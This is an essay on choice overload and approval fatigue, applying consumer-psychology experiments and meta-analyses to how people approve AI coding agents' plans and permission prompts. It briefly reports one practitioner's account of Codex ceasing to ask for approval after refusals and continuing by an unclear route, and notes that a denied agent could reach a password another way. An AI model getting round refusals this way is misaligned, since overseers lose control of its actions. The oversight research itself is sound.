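# Choice overload and approval fatigue when people authorise an AI agent's plans

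## How people authorise an AI agent's plans and actions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask a person, the overseer, for approval before they take some of those actions. With coding agents, the overseer is usually the user who set the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this double role is awkward, because the same person wants the job finished and has to judge whether each step towards it is safe.

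Consumer researchers have reported that large choice sets can harm people choosing from them, especially when time is short. Shoppers regret their choices more, and more of them buy nothing or accept the default. This is called choice overload. AI agents now present their overseers with choices too, so the same harm might arise there, with worse results than an unsatisfactory purchase.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a customer database to a new system. The agent reads the code and proposes three ways to do it: take the service down for a night and copy everything at once, run both databases side by side for a week and then switch, or move one table at a time. Each is a candidate plan, a course of action that the agent has proposed but not yet carried out. The developer picks the second. The agent then asks permission to install a package, connect to the production server,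 create a table, run a copying script, and so on. Each of these questions is a permission prompt, a request that usually concerns a single action. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) call them runtime permission requests, because the agent chooses the actions as the task unfolds.

If the developer goes to lunch halfway through, what happens next depends on the default. "Default" can mean either the outcome when the overseer makes no active choice or the option that the agent or the interface marks in advance as the one to take.

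### Three kinds of request

The simplest request is a single plan to accept or reject. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a "plan mode" in which the agent reads files and writes a plan but does not edit the source code. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the overseer can then accept the plan and let the agent proceed in "auto mode", where a second AI model reviews actions in the overseer's place, accept the plan but require manual approval for each edit, or send the agent back to keep planning. Overseers can also open the plan in a text editor and change it themselves. When overseers accept a plan, they therefore also choose how much of the agent's later work they will see.

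A menu shows several candidate plans together, and the overseer picks one or none. Claude Code has a separate tool for multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic says the agent uses when a task has several valid approaches. The agent writes the question and the options, and Anthropic tells developers who build on the system that they cannot add their own questions. *Human-in-the-Loop*, a set of third-party notes on the tool, says each question has two to four options, each with a label of one to five words and a description of one or two sentences. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes a coding agent that also separates tool approvals from multiple-choice questions. In LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, every multiple-choice question also has an "Other" option, where users can type their own answer.

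These menus are far shorter than the large assortments in consumer experiments, which seems like a reason to expect little overload, but a plan is much harder to judge than most goods. The two-sentence description of "run both databases side by side" may represent several hundred commands.

An approval stream is a series of separate requests that a person approves or rejects one at a time, like the afternoon of permission prompts in the database example. Overseers seem to treat streams and plans differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. The difference in format may not fully explain this gap, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

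Only one plan from a menu goes ahead, so the others do no harm however bad they are, but everything the overseer approves in a batch goes ahead. The two are easy to confuse because they can look almost the same on screen, as when Claude Code's question tool lets the overseer tick several answers. Suppose one of four proposals would delete live customer records, and the overseer reads none of them. If the four are alternatives and the overseer picks one at random, the deletion happens one time in four. If they form a batch and the overseer approves them all, it happens every time. For catching harm, a batch is therefore more like a stream that arrives all at once than like a menu.

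### The levels of automation

The distinction between offering a person many options, a few or one long predates language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors, and included a three-page table grading how much of the work a computer might take over. Most later writers use a shorter version, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

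At level 1 of that version, the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts on its own, and the levels differ only in when it informs the person. It always does so at level 7, only on request at level 8, only if it decides to at level 9, and never at level 10.

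A coding agent's menu of two to four plans sits at level 3, and a single plan that needs a person's approval sits at level 5. Shortening a menu to reduce choice overload is therefore also a step towards more automation on this scale, because whoever cuts twenty possible migrations to three has already made most of the decision.

The levels of automation reflect how many options a system gives a person, but not how often it asks for approval. A system that asks once a day and one that asks every ten seconds can both be at level 5, although one practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

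### Ways out of a request

A shopper overwhelmed by the choices can walk away, which usually means buying nothing and keeping the money. When an overseer walks away from a request, the agent either stops or carries on. The table lists the ways an overseer can avoid fully reviewing a request. "Safe" here means that no harmful action goes ahead without a review.

| Way out | If the agent stops without an answer | If the agent proceeds without an answer |
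|---|---|---|
| Take the recommended plan | Only as safe as the recommendation | The same |
| Approve everything | Unsafe if any item is harmful | The same |
| Reject everything | Safe for the actions refused, but the agent may try another route | The same |
| Defer | Safe, though the work waits | Unsafe once the waiting time ends |
| Let the request time out | Safe, since nothing happens | Unsafe, since an option goes ahead that nobody chose |
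| Switch the checks off | Unsafe, unless another reviewer takes over | The same |

The default matters only when a person defers a decision or lets the request time out, and a single product can have some defaults that deny and others that approve. When Claude Code runs unattended with no permission mode set, it denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or program to grant it. In auto mode, it also denies an action if the review server returns no verdict. According to Anthropic, the "dontAsk" mode also denies actions that need approval, while "bypassPermissions" approves almost all of them.

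With multiple-choice questions, the agent can instead continue without an answer. Timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a blog post by an annoyed user, describes a setting for when the agent continues without a reply: after 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, or never. The user complained that the agent had started to decide on his behalf. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* reports that the agent adopts the option selected in the dialog when the time runs out, and recommends a longer wait or "never" where important decisions are likely. A developer's absence may therefore block a harmless shell command under one setting but let the agent settle the design of a database under another.

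Stopping an agent can also cause problems. A migration that halts halfway can leave some tables in the old system and some in the new, with customers writing to both. A default of "no" usefully ensures that nothing further happens without approval, but it does not guarantee that the agent leaves things in a good state when it stops.

Rejecting an agent's action is also less final than rejecting a product in a shop. When an overseer denies a tool call in Snowflake's agent, the agent receives the denial and any message attached to it, and can adjust its approach. Often that is what the overseer wants. But one of the 18 practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after which it stopped asking and carried on working. The practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits behind the refusals. The study therefore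 distinguishes rejecting one action from rejecting an approach. For example, an agent told not to read a password file could still get the password another way, unless the overseer forbids everything that requires the password. Most prompts record only the rejection of a single action.

People can approve everything out of habit, without any special setting. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6 per cent of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions on permissions said they approve requests by default. People may well under-report this habit.

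Unlike the other ways of avoiding a request, switching the checks off removes later requests as well as the present one. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some prompts for shell commands also include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. Auto mode is less drastic than bypass mode because a second model still blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user returns to manual approval. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, so many users now see frequent prompts only if they choose a mode that produces them or if the second model repeatedly blocks actions. Auto mode also encourages the agent to ask fewer clarifying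 questions, so users see fewer menus.

### The hypothesis in testable form

To test whether choice overload carries over, an experimenter would fix the time an overseer has for one request, keep the quality of the plans the same, and vary only the number of candidate plans, *k*. If the consumer finding holds for overseers, four things should happen as *k* grows:

- overseers report more regret about their decision;
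- more of them opt out, by deferring, letting the time run out, rejecting everything or switching the requests off;
- more of them take the default;
- their catch rate, the share of harmful plans that they refuse, goes down.

The prediction about the catch rate goes beyond the consumer research, where the worst option is usually only disappointing. It is also the most important prediction for safety, because an overseer might be content with a long list of plans and still miss the one that deletes the customer records.

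Two of these measures change with the number of plans offered, *k*, even if overseers' attention stays the same. An overseer who picks at random takes the recommended plan half the time from a menu of two and a quarter of the time from a menu of four. If one plan is harmful, they avoid it half the time with two plans and three-quarters of the time with four. Raw counts would therefore understate any growth in reliance on the recommended plan as menus get longer, and could make longer menus look safer even when overseers check nothing. An experiment has to compare the picks with chance or ask overseers to mark every plan they would refuse.

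If an experiment allows sixty seconds per request, people have thirty seconds for each of two plans but only fifteen for each of four, so any harm from offering more plans could come simply from hurried reading. Allowing thirty seconds per plan instead would isolate the burden of comparing more plans. Both versions are worth running, though the first is closer to the situation of a developer with a deadline.

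A long menu of options and a long stream of requests cause different problems, though both give the overseer more to review. A long menu makes a single decision harder. The expected harm from a long stream is approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny as the overseer handles more requests, even though each decision may be easy. Reducing one can increase the other, as when a designer gathers ten prompts into one batch and the overseer gets fewer requests but a longer list to review at once.

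An experiment can separate choice overload from approval fatigue by giving some overseers two plans per request and others four, and following both groups through fifty requests. A difference between the groups on the first request can only come from the number of plans. A fall in either group's catch rate between the first request and the fiftieth suggests approval fatigue, since the number of plans per request stays the same. Records of ordinary use are a poor substitute, because Claude Code offers at most four options at a time but can prompt users hundreds of times a day if they leave prompts on.

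## What large choice sets do to people who are short of time

### Jam, essays and chocolates

Much of the fame of choice overload comes from three experiments that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, in *When Choice Is Demotivating*. Iyengar and Lepper did not hurry the participants. In the first experiment, they set up a tasting table near the entrance of an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams of one brand, and gave everyone who came to the table a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. Of the shoppers who passed, 60 per cent stopped at the larger display and 40 per cent at the smaller one. But only 3 per cent of the people who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

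Of everyone who walked past, whether or not they stopped, about 12 per cent bought jam when six were on display and about 2 per cent when there were 24. Idle browsers therefore cannot explain the whole gap, although a table of 24 jams may attract people who never meant to buy, which would lower the sales rate among those who stop even without overload.

In the second experiment, Iyengar and Lepper offered students on a psychology course extra credit for writing a short essay, and gave them a list of either 6 or 30 topics. Of the students given 6 topics, 74 per cent handed in an essay, compared with 60 per cent of those given 30. The students with fewer topics also wrote slightly better essays.

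The third experiment also measured people's feelings. Students picked one chocolate from a display of 6 or 30 and ate it. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed the choosing more, but they also found it harder and more frustrating. Afterwards they were less satisfied with their chocolate (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale) and regretted their choice more. Iyengar and Lepper then let the students take their payment as either five dollars or a box of chocolates worth the same. The box was chosen by 48 per cent of the students who had seen six chocolates and 12 per cent of those who had seen 30.

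Other experimenters have often found much smaller effects. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of effectively zero, according to Research Live's *New frontiers*. Even so, large choice sets could still do harm under certain conditions, and a shortage of time is an obvious candidate.

### Regret as a judgement on one's own haste

Inbar, Botti and Hanko (2011), in *Decision speed and choice regret*, proposed that people choosing from a large set often feel short of time even without a deadline. Looking carefully at 30 chocolates takes about five times as long as looking carefully at six, and few people spend that long, so those who choose from the larger display feel that they rushed. Most of them also believe that quick choices are bad, so they conclude that they chose badly and regret it.

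On this account, people regret how they chose, and they can do so even if the chocolate is delicious. Psychologists call this judgement metacognitive because people base it on observing their own thinking. In earlier explanations of choice overload, which focused on the outcome, people with many options feel disappointed because they compare what they got with the best of what they gave up.

More time might make regret worse, because someone who studies a large set at leisure may notice more of its painful trade-offs than someone who chooses in a hurry. Inbar and colleagues therefore began with a small pilot study, in which people chose and ate one chocolate from a set of 6 or 30. For half of them, the experimenter waited in the room and did not mention time. The experimenter told the other half to take their time, then left. People took 30 seconds on average to choose when the experimenter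 waited, and 74 seconds when they were alone.

On a scale from 1 to 7, regret in the first condition averaged 3.10 for the large set and 1.56 for the small one. When people could take their time, the averages were close, at 1.45 and 1.58. The pilot had only about 42 participants, roughly ten in each of its four groups. The experimenter's departure also changed more than the time available, since some people may regret a choice more simply because a stranger watched them make it.

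In Study 1, Inbar and colleagues asked 27 undergraduates at Cornell University to choose a popular film on DVD from either 30 discs or 5, with about a 20 per cent chance of winning the disc they picked. The students who chose from 30 felt more rushed (2.96 against 1.7) and regretted their choice more (2.86 against 1.31). When the researchers controlled for feeling rushed, the number of discs no longer had a clear effect on regret. This fits the proposed explanation that a large set makes people feel rushed, and that feeling rushed makes them regret their choice. But the students reported both feelings after choosing, so those who already regretted their choice may have blamed it on rushing.

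The students with 30 discs spent an average of 79 seconds choosing, against 16 for the small group. Time spent did not predict regret once the analysis included the feeling of rushing, and Inbar and colleagues took this as evidence that believing one has rushed matters more than the actual time spent. However, the comparison uses total time rather than time per disc. Without one student who took ten minutes and 40 seconds, the large group's average falls to about 36 seconds, or little more than a second per disc, while the small group spent about three seconds on each. Most students with 30 discs had looked at them more hastily, so their feeling of having rushed was probably accurate.

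Study 2 is a better test, because it held the time constant and changed only how fast it seemed to pass. Inbar and colleagues gave 166 students exactly two minutes to choose a newly released film from a set of 15 or 45. The students heard a metronome through headphones, and the researchers told them it was background noise to make the task more realistic. It ticked 40 times a minute for some students and 80 times a minute for others.

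| Average score (scale 1 to 7) | 15 films | 45 films |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling rushed, fast metronome | 3.56 | 4.92 |
| Feeling rushed, slow metronome | 3.70 | 3.98 |
| Regret, fast metronome | 1.52 | 2.23 |
| Regret, slow metronome | 1.79 | 1.52 |

The larger set made people feel more rushed and regret their choice more only when the metronome was fast, although students who heard the slow one also had less than three seconds per film. The metronome's speed had no detectable effect on which films people picked, which is evidence against the idea that fast ticking flustered them into worse choices.

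These averages leave out ten people whose regret scores were extreme by a standard statistical rule. Six had the small set and the fast metronome, and four had the large set and the slow metronome. The theory predicts low regret in both groups. Since the regret scale starts at 1 and the averages are near the bottom, the extreme scores were almost certainly high, and removing them moved the results towards the prediction. Inbar and colleagues report in a footnote that the averages follow the same pattern with all 166 people included, but the interaction is no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain why the size of the set seemed to matter more with the fast metronome than with the slow one. People who felt more rushed still regretted their choice more.

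Study 3 tested whether regret depends on the belief that haste is bad. Seventy students had ten seconds to choose a chocolate from a set of 6 or 24, and then ate it. Beforehand, half of them read that psychologists had found that better choices take time and effort. The other half read that people often choose better when they do not think carefully. If regret depends on the belief, the second text should remove the extra regret that comes with choosing from a large set.

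The penalty did disappear among students who had read that quick choices are good. Their regret averaged 2.84 for the large set and 3.06 for the small one, compared with 3.72 and 1.82 among students who had read that quick choices are bad. But more of this change came from the small set, where the reassuring text raised regret by 1.24 points, than from the large set, where it lowered regret by 0.88. The theory doesn't explain why regret over the small set rose.

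The regret score in Study 3 also combined two questions, one directly about regret and the other about whether some chocolates on the table tasted much better than the chosen one. A person who has picked one of 24 chocolates has good grounds to answer yes to the second question without regretting anything, because any of the other 23 might taste better. That question produced by far the stronger result. On the direct question alone, the interaction only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

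All four experiments used modest prizes, and even the most regretful groups reported only mild regret, with average answers to the direct question below the midpoint of the scale. Inbar and colleagues suspect that higher stakes would strengthen the effect, because people more readily blame themselves over an important choice. That is plausible, but people may also take more time when a choice matters, which would give them less reason to regret rushing.

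Haynes (2009), in *Testing the boundaries of the choice overload phenomenon*, had already varied both the number of options and the time allowed. Participants read descriptions of 3 or 10 prizes and chose the one they wanted a chance to win in a draw, with limited or extended time to decide. People with ten prizes and little time found the decision harder and more frustrating than everyone else. The larger set also left people less satisfied with their decisions, but apparently not more regretful. So a hurried choice from a long list can feel worse without leading to the regret that Inbar and colleagues measured.

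### Time pressure and putting off a decision

Across five studies in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* (1999), Dhar and Nowlis found that time pressure made people less likely to put off a decision when the options involved hard trade-offs, but not when the decision was easy. One might expect the opposite for difficult choices if having many options and little time overwhelms people.

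They explain the result by the rules people use to decide. Someone with a free afternoon to choose a flat may weigh a cheap one far from work against an expensive one nearby, find no clear winner, and put off the decision. With only a minute to answer, the same person is more likely to use a simple rule, such as taking the cheapest. Such rules are called noncompensatory, because a strength in one respect cannot make up for a weakness in another. They are quick because they ignore most of the information about the options. Inbar and colleagues knew of this result and predicted that time pressure would still increase regret over large sets. The prediction is consistent with the result, because a person can decide quickly and then regret having done so.

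In *Purchase decision and purchase delay of hedonic and utilitarian products*, Basso, Duschitz and colleagues (2019) tested how the number of options and time pressure together affect whether people put off a purchase. They asked 159 students to imagine shopping online, first for a modem and then for an MP3 player. Each student saw either two or six versions of each product, and could choose one or click "purchase later". Half of the students also saw a timer, set to 30 seconds for two versions and 60 seconds for six.

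| Students who put off buying a modem | Two modems | Six modems |
|---|---|---|
| No timer | 14.3% | 40.6% |
| Timer | 25.0% | 10.2% |

Without a timer, far more students deferred when they had six modems to choose from than when they had two, as the choice overload hypothesis predicts. With a timer, the increase disappeared. Deferral was lower with six modems than with two, although in groups of this size that drop could be chance. The clearest result is that, with six modems, the timer cut deferral from 13 out of 32 students to 5 out of 49. Basso and colleagues think the timer pushed students towards judging the modems on a single feature, as Dhar and Nowlis would expect.

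For MP3 players, neither the timer nor the number of versions made a significant difference. Basso and colleagues attribute this to the type of product, saying that people shop for a modem because they need one and for an MP3 player partly for pleasure. Their experiment does not establish this explanation. Every student chose the modem first, so practice may have affected the MP3 player results, and only 8 of the 159 students put off buying an MP3 player, so there was little deferral for a timer to reduce.

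The time limits were also mild. Basso and colleagues set them to the average time students had taken in an earlier test, so many people could finish a normal comparison before the timer ran out. With ten seconds to compare six modems, some might have given up instead of using a simple rule.

Travellers buying airline tickets also seem to commit more readily when time is short. In *Choice Overload or Time Stress*, Mahmood, Guo and Sismeiro studied searches and purchases at a European online travel agency, where customers saw about seven flights on average. Customers who saw more flights were less likely to buy. This fits choice overload, but the relationship was weaker close to departure, when people probably feel the most pressure. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that travellers with weeks to spare hold out for an ideal flight, then settle for having a ticket at all as the date approaches.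 Someone who keeps looking for a better fare a month ahead may be acting sensibly, without being overloaded.

Mahmood and colleagues then built a mock travel website and showed 205 people either 6 or 12 flights, with departure in 7 or 30 days. Some pages carried a notice that only three seats were left. The number of flights made no significant difference to the purchase rate, which was 80 per cent with 6 flights and 83 per cent with 12. Urgency raised the rate from 77 to 86 per cent when departure was in 7 days rather than 30, and from 75 to 88 per cent when the page carried the notice about seats.

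These results undermine the prediction that overseers will opt out when they have little time and a longer menu. Hurried overseers may instead be more inclined to pick something. That would be good for a shop, but an overseer who picks a plan because it has the fewest steps may overlook a step that deletes customer records.

### Defaults and two-second decisions

People who are short of time can also leave the default in place, which takes even less effort than a simple rule. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) examined this in four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*. Participants earned a bonus of ten cents and then decided whether to give it to a children's cancer charity. The default was to donate for half of the participants and to keep the money for the other half.

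In the first experiment, 122 people took as long as they wished. Overall the default made no difference, since 50 per cent donated when donation was the default and 48 per cent when it was not. But people who decided in less than 1.6 seconds donated more often when donation was the default, and people who took longer than 3.9 seconds donated less often. Fast and slow deciders may differ in other ways, so in the remaining experiments White and colleagues gave some people two seconds and let others take as long as they liked.

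In the second experiment, where the donation was imaginary, 73 per cent of people with two seconds to decide donated when donating was the default, against 31 per cent when it was not. With unlimited time, the corresponding figures were 50 and 57 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The later experiments gave similar results. When White and colleagues pooled all their data, including some pilot studies, the default raised the donation rate by 45 percentage points for people with little time (78 against 33 per cent) and by 10 points for people with more time (61 against 51 per cent).

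These results support the idea that people in a hurry rely more on defaults. They also raise a question about the account of Inbar and colleagues, who attribute the harm to feeling rushed. White and colleagues found that the effect depended on the actual time available rather than on that feeling. In their third experiment, people with two seconds to decide did not report having noticeably less time than people with no limit. In the fourth, the researchers told only some of the 637 US participants about the time limit. Among people with two seconds, the default made a difference of 46 points for those who knew about the limit and 65 points for those who did not. White and colleagues suggest that people who are warned about the limit guard against the default's influence.

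Both findings can be true, because regret may depend on how people felt while choosing, while reliance on a default may depend on how much they had time to do. If so, an overseer could come to rely heavily on a default without ever feeling rushed, and would have no reason to slow down.

Some participants with two seconds may also have simply run out of time. One option was already selected when the page appeared, so anyone who did not change it in time ended up with that default. White and colleagues acknowledge that a short limit can work this way, although the people with two seconds did not report any more trouble responding. Whether someone accepted the default or failed to change it makes no difference to the charity, but it matters to anyone trying to help overseers, because more time would help a person who ran out of it but might do nothing for one who was content with the default.

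The effect may also fade once people have more than a few seconds. White and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which time made no difference to the effect of defaults. In one, people took between about 20 seconds and a minute to choose light bulbs, and in the other, they took four and a half to five minutes to choose hotel amenities. Two pilot studies of their own, with longer time limits, also found no significant effect of the default. People could realistically approve a familiar shell command in two seconds, but they would need much longer to read three plans for moving a database. Experiments with such short limits therefore bear more closely on permission prompts than on menus.

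### Regret, deferral, defaults and wrong choices

Few of these researchers measured the same thing, and some of them did not vary the number of options at all.

| Experiments | What the researchers varied | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Iyengar and Lepper | Number of options | Purchases, essays handed in, satisfaction, regret |
| Inbar and colleagues | Number of options, with time, felt pace or beliefs about haste | Regret |
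| Haynes | Number of options and time | Difficulty, frustration, satisfaction, regret |
| Dhar and Nowlis | Time and difficulty of the choice | Deferral |
| Basso and colleagues | Number of options and time | Deferral |
| Mahmood and colleagues (experiment) | Number of options, days to departure, scarcity notice | Purchases |
| White and colleagues | Time and default | Donations |

White and colleagues offered only a choice between donating and keeping the money, so their experiments cannot show whether a longer menu pushes people towards the default. Basso and colleagues did not ask whether the students who chose a modem under time pressure regretted it afterwards. A timer could easily reduce deferral and increase regret at once, and a researcher who measured only one would see only the benefit or only the harm.

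None of these outcomes shows that anyone chose wrongly. Preferring caramel to nougat, for example, is not an error. Basso and colleagues deliberately kept the differences between the modems small so that none was clearly better than the rest. That makes sense in a study of deferral, but it means that no choice of modem was wrong. The marks in Iyengar and Lepper's essay experiment come closest to an outside standard, but they measured how well students wrote, not how well they chose a topic.

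Deferring can be the right decision, such as when an overseer puts off choosing because none of the plans for moving a database includes a backup. In a consumer experiment, the same behaviour would count as a sign of overload.

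## How reliable choice overload is and when it appears

### An average close to zero

Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket, again with 6 or 24 jams. His sample of 504 people was about twice as large as the original experiment's, but the larger display did not make people less likely to buy jam. Rainer Greifeneder also found no harm from a larger choice of chocolates, and Scheibehenne found none with jelly beans.

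After these failures, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled every relevant experiment they could find, published or not, in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010). The pool had 50 experiments with 5,036 people. Some experimenters compared small and large sets under more than one condition, so there were 63 comparisons, typically of about 6 options with 24 or 30.

To put jam sales and chocolate ratings on one scale, the meta-analysis expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's responses vary. A score of 0.5 means that the larger set did worse by half a standard deviation, and a negative score means that it did better. The average was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, which is consistent with a slight average harm but not a large one.

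The results varied more than chance would easily explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues attributed 68 per cent of the variation to real differences between the experiments. Most of that came from a few extreme results. When they removed the six highest and six lowest, the average effect stayed near zero and that share fell to 22 per cent. Journal articles also reported more overload than unpublished work, which suggests that journals were more likely to publish striking results. The number of options in the larger set did not predict how much overload an experimenter found.

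Scheibehenne and colleagues could not test the effect of time pressure across the pool because too few experiments had varied it. They noted separately that studies by Haynes and by Inbar and colleagues had found overload only among people who were short of time. The largest overload effect in the pool, 1.21, comes from the hurried half of the pilot study by Inbar and colleagues, which had just 21 people.

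### What an average of opposite results can show

An average effect near zero can mean that extra options make no difference to anyone, or that they harm some people and help others. In several of the pooled experiments, researchers compared the same small and large sets under two conditions and often got very different results.

| Options compared | Little or no harm from the larger set | Harm from the larger set |
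|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | −0.36 (people with an ideal chocolate in mind) | 0.72 (people without one) |
| 6 or 30 pencils | −0.12 (one feature described) | 0.81 (six features) |
| 6 or 30 MP3 players | −0.28 (four features described) | 0.54 (nine features) |
| 10 or 50 jelly beans | −0.67 (decided whether to buy, then picked) | 0.22 (picked, then decided whether to buy) |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | 0.08 (unhurried) | 1.21 (hurried) |

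The two results for MP3 players average 0.13, which describes neither group. Such an average is a reasonable guess about the effect of a larger set of options when nothing else is known about the shopper or the goods, but it cannot be used to predict what will happen to a hurried shopper comparing nine features. It also does not show that harm and benefit balance out in ordinary shops, because it depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. Twenty more experiments with nine-feature MP3 players would probably raise the average without any change in how people shop.

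Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman raised a similar objection in a comment in the same issue of the journal. They argued that such experiments are too different to pool meaningfully, and that an average effect of zero does not contradict the overload hypothesis.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011), in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, answered that most of the experimenters had been looking for a plain effect of having more options. They also recalculated the average effect without the results that critics might think unsuitable. It was 0.04 when they left out people who had prior preferences or little time, and 0.14 when they also left out their own experiments, which they still could not distinguish from zero. The second estimate leaves some room for the critics' view because it rests on only 37 comparisons, and a modest effect is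 harder to detect in a smaller pool.

Scheibehenne and colleagues' argument about preferences is stronger. The 2010 analysis had found that people who already know what they want do better with more options. In 58 of the 63 comparisons, people had no strong preferences, and overload still did not appear reliably. Lacking a favourite may therefore be necessary for overload but not enough to cause it. They also warned that if defenders of the hypothesis can add a new condition after every failure, no experiment could refute it.

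### Four conditions

In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) pooled 99 results from 7,202 people. They identified four conditions that make overload more likely, and each had a reliable effect. Once they accounted for these conditions, the overall effect of larger sets was also statistically significant.

- Complexity of the choice set depends on how the options compare with each other. Three laptops are a complex set if one is the lightest, another the fastest and the third the cheapest. If one laptop is best in every respect, the set is simple.
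- Difficulty of the task depends on the circumstances in which someone chooses. The same laptops are harder to choose between if the shop lists twenty features for each, or closes in five minutes.
- Uncertainty of preference is how unsure people are about what they want. Someone buying a first laptop may not know whether to care more about weight or speed.
- The decision goal is what the person is trying to achieve. Someone who wants to buy a laptop with as little effort as possible is more prone to overload than someone who enjoys looking.

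*On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) lists time limits under task difficulty, along with the number of features described, the layout of the information and whether people have to account for their decision. Evidence that difficult tasks increase overload may therefore come from experiments on long descriptions or poor layouts rather than on time limits.

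Misuraca and colleagues also cite Inbar and colleagues as evidence that time pressure makes people more likely to defer a decision, but those experiments measured regret. Chernev and colleagues go further, saying researchers can use regret, satisfaction, deferral and willingness to switch interchangeably as measures of overload. The experiments on hurried shoppers cast doubt on this, because they suggest that a deadline can raise regret while making people defer less.

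### Having to give reasons

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2009), in *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, looked for conditions that produce choice overload in experiments with 598 people choosing restaurants, charities and classical music. They tested, among other things, how attractive the options were, how much people knew about them, and whether people tend to hold out for the best option. Having to justify the choice was the only condition that seemed to produce overload.

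In one experiment in the United States, participants received a dollar and could keep it or give it to a charity on a list. When the list had 5 charities, 81 per cent gave the dollar away, compared with 87 per cent each for lists of 40 and 79. In a later experiment in Berlin, people who donated a euro also had to write down why they had picked that charity and not another. There, 88 per cent donated with 5 charities on the list, 72 per cent with 40 and 74 per cent with 80.

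People also wrote longer explanations when they chose from the two longer lists, at about 100 characters compared with 74 for the short one. A reason such as "it helps children" may single out one charity among five but fit a dozen among eighty, so people with a long list need to explain more. They could avoid explaining by not donating.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Each group in Berlin had only about 40 people, and the differences were barely significant. Scheibehenne and colleagues also urge caution because they compared separate experiments instead of varying the need for reasons within one. The experiments differed in other ways too. The Americans were giving away a dollar they had just received for the purpose, while the Berlin participants had to pay from money they had earned in an earlier task.

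### A curve with a moving peak

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, tried to explain how the two meta-analyses could disagree. They start from the idea that a longer list is more likely to contain something a person likes but takes more effort to compare. If the better chance of finding something outweighs the extra effort at first but not later, satisfaction rises with the number of options, peaks and then falls.

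Most experimenters compare only two points on this curve. Suppose a novice is happiest with 8 wines to choose from and an expert with 20. Moving from 6 wines to 18 takes the novice well past the peak and the expert towards it, so an experiment would probably find overload among novices and the opposite among experts. Both would be happier with 4 wines than with 2, and neither would be happier with 50 than with 40.

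If the peak differs between groups of people, experimental results should differ most when the set sizes lie around the peaks. Zhang and Xu prove that if everyone's peak were in the same place and only the steepness of the curve varied, results near the peak should be similar, because all the experiments there would find little change. They also prove that if satisfaction only rose or only fell with more options, results could not differ most in the middle.

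Zhang and Xu then examined the results that Chernev and colleagues had pooled, leaving out experiments in which people chose between a small and a large set instead of choosing an option. The results differed most when the two set sizes averaged 10 to 12, as in a comparison of 4 options with 16. They conclude that overload is real but begins at different numbers of options depending on the circumstances. On this view, the average effect across many experiments could be near zero even though almost everyone would be overloaded by enough options.

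This is an elegant use of old data, but the evidence for the curve is indirect. Experiments that deliberately compare people with and without a favourite will produce widely different results. If those experiments used medium-sized sets more often, results would vary most for medium-sized sets for that reason. Zhang and Xu found the same pattern when they removed studies one at a time, but that check cannot rule out the effect of a design choice shared by several studies.

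The data also provide little evidence about time limits. Zhang and Xu expect hurried people to reach their peak with fewer options, which is plausible. But none of the studies of task difficulty in their data compared two set sizes whose average fell between 6.5 and 16, the range where the disagreement should be easiest to see.

### Overload that the usual test misses

Researchers who measure choice overload by how often people keep the default usually test whether more people keep it when there are more options. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2024), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that this test can miss overload. A larger set is more likely to contain an option someone prefers to the default, so without overload the share who keep the default should fall, often by a lot. If it falls by less than it should, some people may have been overloaded even though the usual test doesn't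 detect it.

In the jam experiment, the default was to buy nothing, and about 12 per cent of passers-by bought a jar when the table held six jams. The other 88 per cent presumably found nothing they wanted enough. Suppose that every jam has the same chance of appealing to a shopper, whatever the shopper thinks of the others. Twenty-four jams are four sets of six, so the share who find nothing in any of them is

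0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.60.

About 40 per cent of passers-by should therefore buy from the larger table. Dean and colleagues get 38 per cent because they round the chance of someone buying each jam to 2 per cent. If 20 per cent had bought, the larger table would have counted as an improvement on 12 per cent under the usual test, even though that is only half the expected number of buyers. Actual sales were about 2 per cent, so the original experiment shows choice overload even under the usual test.

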